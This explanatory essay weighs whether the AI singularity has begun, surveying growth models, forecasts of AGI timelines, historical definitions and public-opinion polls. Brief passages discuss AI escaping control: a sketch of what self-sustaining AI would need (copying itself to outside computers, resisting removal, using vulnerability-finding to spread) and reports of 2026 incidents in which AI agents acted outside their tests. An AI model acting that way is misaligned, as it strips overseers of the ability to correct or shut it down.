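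Physical work may hold AI back for longer. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that making robots at scale could remain a bottleneck even if robotics improves as fast as language models. It still predicts that AI's influence will spread well beyond software, because the best coding models are trained on very general data and are often good at other tasks.

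Slow productivity growth can be a stage on the way to faster growth. The Economist's *The AI boom* describes a "J-curve", in which firms first divert time and money to learning a technology and redesigning their work. Measured productivity suffers at first, then surges when the effort pays off. Economists behind the idea think AI may already be having this effect, though not by much. But a disappointing technology would also produce weak productivity figures, so we cannot tell from them whether a surge will follow.

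Productivity may also jump at certain thresholds. Nordhaus observes that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot. The same could apply to any job that AI learns to do without human help.

A fast-growing sector can stay almost invisible in national statistics for a long time. Suppose a fully automated sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%:

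| Year | Automated sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 47% |

For the first three years, the sector's effect on national growth would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year. Four years later, growth would be faster than in Anthropic's extreme scenario. OpenAI's reported sales have been growing even faster than the sector in this example, so steady national growth today is weak evidence against a rapid change within a decade.

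Treating the table as a forecast would be a mistake, though. Hanson notes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole and almost always slow down once the size of the whole limits them. Falling prices can also shrink a sector's share of the economy while its physical output grows rapidly, as Nordhaus found for consumer goods. An AI industry that keeps doubling the work it does will change national growth only if customers keep spending more on it, or if cheap AI makes the rest of the economy much more productive.

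## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier dates fared?

Current forecasts of when AI will outperform people at most intellectual work range from next year to the second half of the century. The earliest predictions gave dates that have already passed without such machines. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores, however, have mostly underestimated how fast the scores would rise. Since METR's November report on Anthropic, several forecasters have moved their dates earlier by years.

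### The early dates

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and ten years later he moved the date to 2040. Their forecasts, and those of Vinge and Kurzweil, stand as follows in late 2026:

| Forecast | Criterion | Verdict |
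|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | A machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | Failed |
| Moravec (1988): human-level AI by 2010 | Supercomputers match human intelligence | Failed |
| Moravec (1988): enough computing power for it before 2010 | Computers have the power that human-level AI needs | Cannot be judged, because nobody knows how much it needs |
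| Moravec (1998): human-level AI by 2040, far beyond it by 2050 | Machines match people, then far surpass them | Stands |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Something more intelligent than people exists | Stands until the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI by 2029 | A machine matches people across intellectual work | Stands until the end of 2029 |
| Kurzweil (2005): singularity by 2045 | People multiply their intelligence a billionfold | Stands, but no agreed scale could show a billionfold gain |

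The remaining dates have not been tested, so they are little evidence of how well the people who chose them can forecast. Forecasters can also replace a date before it fails, as Moravec did.

A prediction is harder to prove wrong when its criterion is vague. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The first date passed, but in November he announced that superintelligence had arrived, which would make the second prediction correct by his own judgment.

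### Do AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

In a survey published in 2017, researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the respondents, 12% said the argument was quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

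Half of them therefore gave the argument at least an even chance. AI Impacts repeated the question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the share was 54%, so opinion had hardly changed over the years in which GPT-3 appeared. The argument assumes AI that already does nearly all research, so a respondent could accept it and still think such AI was a century away.

Questions about self-improvement without that starting point get very different answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 26.2% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample was small, and the poll's definition was looser, requiring only that a system help create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement.

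### The present spread

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will have a 50% chance of existing. It defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports answers of 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

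The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
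- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the "first general AI system" has to pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also do well on exam and programming questions, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A separate question about "weakly general AI" has easier tests and doesn't require a robot.

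The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so capable that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast | When made | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
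| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | A system passes the easier tests | August 2028 |
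| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | A system passes the harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists, assuming no major deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do any occupation made up of those tasks, so the dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that the researchers are not sure why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of single tasks in one case and whole professions in the other. Whatever the reason, the wording of the question matters more than decades of apparent disagreement between forecasters.

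The dates also depend on the forecasts' conditions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. If it does, the median forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that condition, the chance would reach 50% in about 2057. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that neither governments nor companies slow AI development, though the group urges them to. If they do slow it, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

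Different definitions explain at most part of the gap between these two groups' forecasts. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than the institute's AGI. Its members put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Much of this gap comes from different views of how strongly AI will speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways better AI helps AI research. More capable systems can take over more of the research tasks, and more efficient ones can do their existing tasks with less computation. In this model, progress accelerates without extra chips or people only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

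Recent data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough for an intelligence explosion and that efficiency is very close to the threshold for one. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined, so forecasters can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion.

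The respondents differ too. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, before most of the recent acceleration. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and it probably reached too few from the leading companies, which now publish less. Members of the AI Futures Project have the latest data, but they are a small group known for expecting rapid change.

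### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its best-known forecast, in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as close to the single most likely year, but not all of them thought the change had an even chance of happening by then.

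Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. So a forecaster can honestly publish a story set in 2027 while expecting the events to happen later.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions and judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event set in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028. This is a good result for such a specific forecast, though the project was grading its own work and the most dramatic events were not yet due.

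AI Futures Project's dates have moved back and forth. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo said at the time that his own date was around 2030, The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

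By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had instead moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes, but the forecasters stopped relying solely on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding.

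### Revisions since METR's report

METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from this that AI alone produced a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months before their update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their December 2025 revision had therefore moved their forecast of AI's speed-up in the wrong direction.

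Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous date was about 2030. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. That date deserves less weight because it comes from unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction, and they have not worked out why it did.

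Paul Christiano, who had predicted a gradual takeoff, now sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such short dates outliers and reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

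The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. One answer is that METR, unlike the companies, has no commercial interest in saying it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI and Google figures on how their staff use AI for real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This seriously challenges forecasts that treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of a real job. The challenge to METR's finding is weaker, because Naam uses little or no data from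 Anthropic, which has released less detail.

### Have forecasters been too slow or too fast?

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so almost all the progress expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks.

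The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at the same success rate. Experts gave even odds of this happening by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. If the time horizon grows from 3 hours and 6 minutes at METR's long-run rate, doubling every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure", so it may be hard to tell when a model reaches eight hours.

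Other forecasts have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

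Company leaders mostly erred the other way, predicting advances slightly too early. Todd finds that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. One of the boldest corporate forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

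Longer-range forecasts are harder to score. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI might need, using comparisons such as the human brain, and projected that developers could afford it around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the role of computing power but calls the date about twenty years too late. AGI by most definitions has not arrived, so that verdict relies on newer forecasts. If those are too early, her error may be smaller than twenty years.

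### From benchmarks to a singularity

A forecaster who keeps underestimating benchmark progress should probably expect AGI sooner. But the missed forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. Reasoning models improved results on many benchmarks at once, so one unexpected advance could make dozens of forecasts too low.

The missed forecasts are even weaker evidence for a singularity. An intelligence explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising, but forecasters can underestimate progress year after year even when its rate is steady. Good and Moravec predicted machines that equal or surpass people, which is closer to what a singularity requires than any benchmark score, and their dates were too early.

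In one survey question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave level 10 an 8.5% chance. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer but still thought AI was most likely to matter about as much as electricity.

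## Do today's systems meet any definition of the singularity?

Today's AI systems do not meet the definitions that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave. They fit Altman's "gentle" singularity, but his version sets no threshold, so almost any period of steady progress would fit it. They meet Clark's definition, a drastic acceleration of science as a whole, only partly at best. Discoveries have clearly sped up in software security and probably in mathematics, but these fields are a small part of science.

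Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, tried one definition after another in the summer of 2026 and rejected them all. Some of his reasons are better than others:

| Definition | Marcus's reason for rejecting it | How good the reason is |
|---|---|---|
| An age of abundance | It has not come, and employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring | Good, but Vinge thought that riches alone would not make a singularity |
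| Technology grows beyond human control | People can still switch AI off | Good for any single system, weaker for the industry |
| People merge with machines and become much smarter (Kurzweil) | Brain-computer interfaces are nowhere near this | Strong |
| People can no longer see into the future | He doesn't think that moment has come | Weak, because he mostly just asserts it |
| A machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (Good) | AI can do at most two of ten expert tasks he chose | Strong, because a single lasting failure is enough |

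### Does a model have to rewrite itself?

On the University of Sydney's website, Riemer and Peter follow Vinge in defining the singularity as machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that the models Altman sells do neither. A deployed model cannot change its own parameters (weights), so it stays the same no matter how many conversations it has.

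That is true of the model, but the loop can run through the company that makes it. Engineers use one model to write training code and prepare practice problems for the next, then use that model, which has new weights, to build the one after it. This is enough for Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better machine and can itself stay the same. Such close work between engineers and models also resembles one of Vinge's four routes, in which people become superhuman through close links with computers.

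However, a loop of this kind is not enough for a singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked flint. One of his examples from computing is the compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers routinely use a compiler to build its own next version, and nobody calls this a singularity, because people supply all the ideas. The important question is therefore how much of the inventing the machine does, and at Anthropic, AI still mostly assists human researchers.

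Fixed weights do slow recursive self-improvement. Bostrom sees its "first stirrings" but says that today's models cannot learn continually, according to The Week. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". To retain a lesson from earlier work, a model has to rely on written notes until its developer trains the lesson into a new version.

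Even fully automated AI research might not produce general superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) describes the industry's default view that superintelligence in every field will arrive soon after AI research is automated. Companies have therefore concentrated on coding and AI research. But the view is right only if getting better at AI research also makes systems better at everything else. A company could automate the design of models that write superb code and still have no good way to train or test a model's judgement in a courtroom.

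### Can machines surpass people without a ladder?

Riemer and Peter also object that machines and people can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. If they are right, "more intelligent than humans" is a confused phrase as well as a false description of today's AI. Mike Brock's *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) offers some historical support. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something to measure, "is what the tests test". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed.

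How a system ranks in intelligence can depend on the definition used. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* contrasts the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring skills, with Bostrom's, which is roughly skill at finding means to an end. A model that needed a library's worth of text to learn what a child learns from a few conversations could do well by Bostrom's definition and badly by Chollet's.

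But judging superiority doesn't always require a common scale. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, she is the better decathlete however the judges weight the events. The weights matter only if each athlete wins some events. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual activity, so it doesn't need a common scale. Today's systems don't meet it because their results are mixed.

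Marcus's ten tasks come from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. After Marcus counted AI's successes, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and its help strengthens the case that AI can make discoveries. But even nine successes out of ten would not meet Good's definition. Altman also places such a machine in the future. He suggested in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in all areas by 2030, according to Vesti.bg's *Чаках това през целия си живот*.

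Patria.cz's *Umělá superinteligence je tu* quotes Noah Smith's argument that AI is already superintelligent. Smith thinks it is unreasonable to require AI to beat people at every task. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and Smith's rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can, but nobody concludes that people are unintelligent. AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once.

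This is a good answer to anyone who treats a single silly mistake as proof that AI is stupid, but it is less convincing about the weaknesses that matter most. People can run the world without a chimpanzee's working memory, but almost every job requires learning from experience and using judgement in unfamiliar situations. Smith himself suggests that people may be close to the attainable maximum in intuition, judgement and learning from small amounts of data. If so, AI could stay superintelligent in his sense forever without becoming the machine Good described.

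### What would "beyond human control" require?

Marcus says people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. The second point weakens the first. A company can shut down its own model, but stopping AI development everywhere would require rival companies and governments to agree, and each would gain by carrying on while the others stopped. If greed always prevents such an agreement, people will be unable to stop AI development even though each company can shut down its own models. That would still be a failure of people to control one another, rather than a failure to control the AI. Countries have the same trouble agreeing to cut carbon emissions, although they still control their power stations.

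Requiring self-sustaining AI, which Brian Jackson described to Quiroz-Gutierrez, is a more demanding test. Such a system would probably have to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, keep them running and survive attempts to remove it.

High intelligence would not guarantee any of this. Bostrom has compared people's future with that of gorillas, whose fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that this comparison doesn't identify what the machine can do or explain how that becomes power over people who may resist it. The objection is fair, and researchers can begin to answer it for some abilities. For example, a system that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities has one of the skills it would need to spread to other people's computers.

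Both sides cite the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their tests. Crowcroft blames badly configured security, while Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* treats the incidents as signs of a danger that could come before any singularity.

Loss of control is a poor test for Good's singularity because either could happen without the other. A computer worm can be very hard to stop without being intelligent, and Good hoped his ultraintelligent machine would be docile.

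### Could anyone notice crossing the horizon?

A traveller could drift over a black hole's event horizon without noticing, as Bostrom describes, if the black hole is big enough. The gravity of a small one would stretch the traveller and tear them apart first. At the horizon of one with 100 million times the Sun's mass, the stretching would be far too weak to feel.

The traveller could still work out that they had crossed the horizon. For a black hole that isn't spinning, the horizon's radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and c is the speed of light. That is about 3 kilometres for each solar mass. A traveller who knew the mass and their distance from the centre would know which side of the horizon they were on, even if nothing looked different. The claim "we have crossed" is testable in physics because a well-tested theory gives the horizon's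 location, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

Without a definition of the singularity, comparing it to an event horizon doesn't help the people who say it has begun. If nobody inside can notice the crossing, Altman can't have noticed it either. The impression that the singularity is still ahead is no better as evidence, because, as naml.us' *The event horizon is near* notes, the horizon always appears further down to someone falling in.

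The claim that AI has crossed an event horizon predicts no visible difference today, but it can still be tested later because it implies that people can no longer turn back. If governments halted the development of more capable AI for twenty years, or if progress stalled for that long, it would be reasonable to conclude that AI had not crossed an event horizon in 2026. Confirming the claim would take much longer than refuting it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. An executive who announces it now is therefore making a forecast, and should say what would prove it wrong.

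Vinge's criterion, the loss of our ability to predict the future, is easier to check. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quotes Vinge's description of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". He then predicts developments in the coming years, including faster science and great wealth. If his models are still good enough to make these predictions, the point Vinge described has not arrived.

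### What is left in the gentle singularity?

Altman keeps three of the older claims about the singularity: that technology builds on itself and grows exponentially, as Kurzweil says; that AI helps to build better AI, as Good expected, though for now only in a "larval" form; and that the process leads to superintelligence. He drops the sudden break and most of the unpredictability, since he forecasts the next steps year by year. He also drops Vinge's order of events, in which superhuman intelligence comes first and causes the singularity.

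Altman and Kurzweil both describe a smooth curve, although Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's version with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's. But Kurzweil set the singularity at a specific level, a billionfold increase in intelligence, and Altman doesn't give one.

This makes "we are now in the singularity" hard to interpret, because a pure exponential has no special year. Altman could say that 2026 is special because AI has reached a certain level of ability, but then he needs to name the level. Or he could say that AI has begun speeding up its own development. In that case the growth rate should rise, and progress would no longer follow a single smooth exponential, unless AI's help only makes up for research problems getting harder.

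A singularity could be gradual and still be real, just as children become adults without changing on any particular day. But Altman would need to describe a "before" and "after" that differ as clearly as a five-year-old and a forty-year-old. Instead, he describes wonders that soon become routine, which has been true of new technology for at least a century.

In Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, Bostrom says that people find it easier to take superintelligence seriously when systems improve every year. A sudden scientific discovery would have left much less time to prepare and to draw attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values. In this sense, "gentle" describes how much warning people get, and it could be accurate whether or not "singularity" is the right word.

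### How much does the dispute matter?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) avoids the label and separates the beliefs behind it. Many people in AI expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world almost at once. Williams observes that each belief is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale.

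He defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts this combination. One reason is that extraordinary events are rare, so predictions of them need extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no decisive objection, and the strongest ones concern speed and scale without disputing the direction. A general distrust of dramatic predictions has also misled careful people. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

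The separation isn't complete, because a small difference in the strength of the self-improvement loop decides whether it runs away or fades. But loops just above and just below the threshold between the two can both produce enormous gains, so Williams's main point still holds. It also shows the problem with announcing the singularity in 2026, because the announcement is about timing and scale, the parts that a responsible sceptic can still doubt.

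In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith doubts that people should be arguing about an intelligence explosion, and argues that if one is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith, like Vinge, doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He adds that AI safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

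This argument assumes an almost instantaneous explosion, as in Vinge's novels. If the loop were only slightly above the threshold, the explosion would take years, and slowing it down would give people more time both before and during it. Two to five extra years could also be very valuable to safety researchers, though Smith calls them "small potatoes".

His stronger argument is that people might be unable to tell an intelligence explosion from the steady progress they already have. In about three years, AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and this does not count as an explosion. Smith's own wording shows how easy the two are to confuse. In July he wrote on Noahpinion that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", but in November he treated the explosion as something that might never happen.

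Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Studies of electrification and of computerised machinery found that a technology adds little to productivity until it is worth adopting, then raises it very quickly in the places that adopt it, and then the gains stop. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities". On this view, a programmer's work in 2026 could have changed completely within a year while a nurse's had hardly changed.

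## How does the language affect what the public, investors and governments expect?

Calling the present a singularity could affect how AI develops even if the description is wrong, because people act on what they expect. Precise forecasts have had this effect on other technologies, but there is little evidence about the effect of the word "singularity". Americans became much more worried about AI around the time of ChatGPT's release, and their overall attitude toward it has hardly changed since. AI companies gain when investors expect more, though some of the companies' leaders also ask for slower progress. Governments have begun to use "super intelligence" in the names of agreements that are much more ordinary in content.

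### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. If enough customers believe a false rumour that their bank is failing, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It argues that people's response to AI will depend partly on the meaning they give it, and that many scenarios of AI catastrophe leave this out.

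The study of such effects in technology is called the sociology of expectations. According to Barkett's summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Brown and Michael think this matters most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown that it is useful (*A Sociology of Expectations*, 2003).

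Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle that starts with a vague promise about a possible world. Researchers and funders turn the promise into specific requirements, which justify a budget and a project, and the results feed into the next promise. After several rounds, the technology may or may not come close to the promise. Expectations can also collapse, as they have in information technology and biotechnology, and then grow again around the same idea or a revised one. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers in this field, observes that early hype is often far out of proportion to the eventual outcome.

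Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that shaped an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew a graph with five points and predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for at least a decade, reaching 65,000 in 1975. The forecast was quite accurate.

The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* that chip makers came to organise themselves around the law because it helped them coordinate. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. They have to start work long before the chip exists, without knowing exactly what the others are doing. With a shared target, they all know what to have ready and when. An industry roadmap eventually set targets for almost every part of the process, and executives felt bound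 by them because they believed their partners and competitors did too. Moore said the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

Others, including the writer Kevin Kelly, think that the materials determined the pace and that people could do little to change it. Both explanations are probably partly right. Setting a target cannot make an impossible chip work, but shrinking transistors takes research, and firms would have stopped paying for it if the market for chips had disappeared.

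Moore's law also looks more accurate than it was, because people kept changing it. Mollick (2006) traces the versions. Moore first predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he predicted that this would slow to every two years by 1980, but it slowed almost at once, because a new kind of memory chip he was counting on failed. Popular accounts often say eighteen months. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, doubling every eighteen months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. The industry also switched to plotting memory chips when microprocessors fell below the curve, since memory chips were easier to pack with transistors.

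"Singularity" has survived in a similar way. Vinge meant a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, while Altman uses the word for a gentler change. But every version of Moore's law contained a number that a company could meet or miss, whereas hearing that the singularity has begun doesn't help an engineer decide what to build by next year. OpenAI's target of an AI researcher by March 2028 is much closer to the targets that chip makers took from Moore's law. In Borup and Konrad's terms, the 2028 system is one of the requirements that can follow from the vague promise of a singularity.

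Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict, as the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 would if governments and companies took the group's advice to slow development.

### What does the public expect?

The big surveys ask about AI in general, not about a singularity. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results:

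| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 figures come from 3,488 adults who took part between 22 and 28 June, according to SSRS (2026), a survey company.

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by far the largest change. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since. Ipsos connects the shift with the introduction of ChatGPT. The timing fits, but a survey cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of what people said about it in those months.

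Concern rose by two points between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, which could easily be sampling error. So the growing use of "singularity" in the industry that year had no visible effect on this measure. However, the 2026 survey ended just before Altman and Musk declared in July that the singularity had arrived, so it did not measure the public's reaction to the boldest claims.

More specific expectations have changed. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that age group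 has been.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a larger survey of 5,119 adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February. In it, 63% say AI is advancing too quickly, 19% say the pace is about right and 2% say it is too slow. Over the next 20 years, 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Fewer expect a negative effect on their own lives (31%), and more expect a positive one (23%).

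About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew changed its question slightly. Americans have not become more enthusiastic as use has grown. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most likely of any age group to expect AI to harm society.

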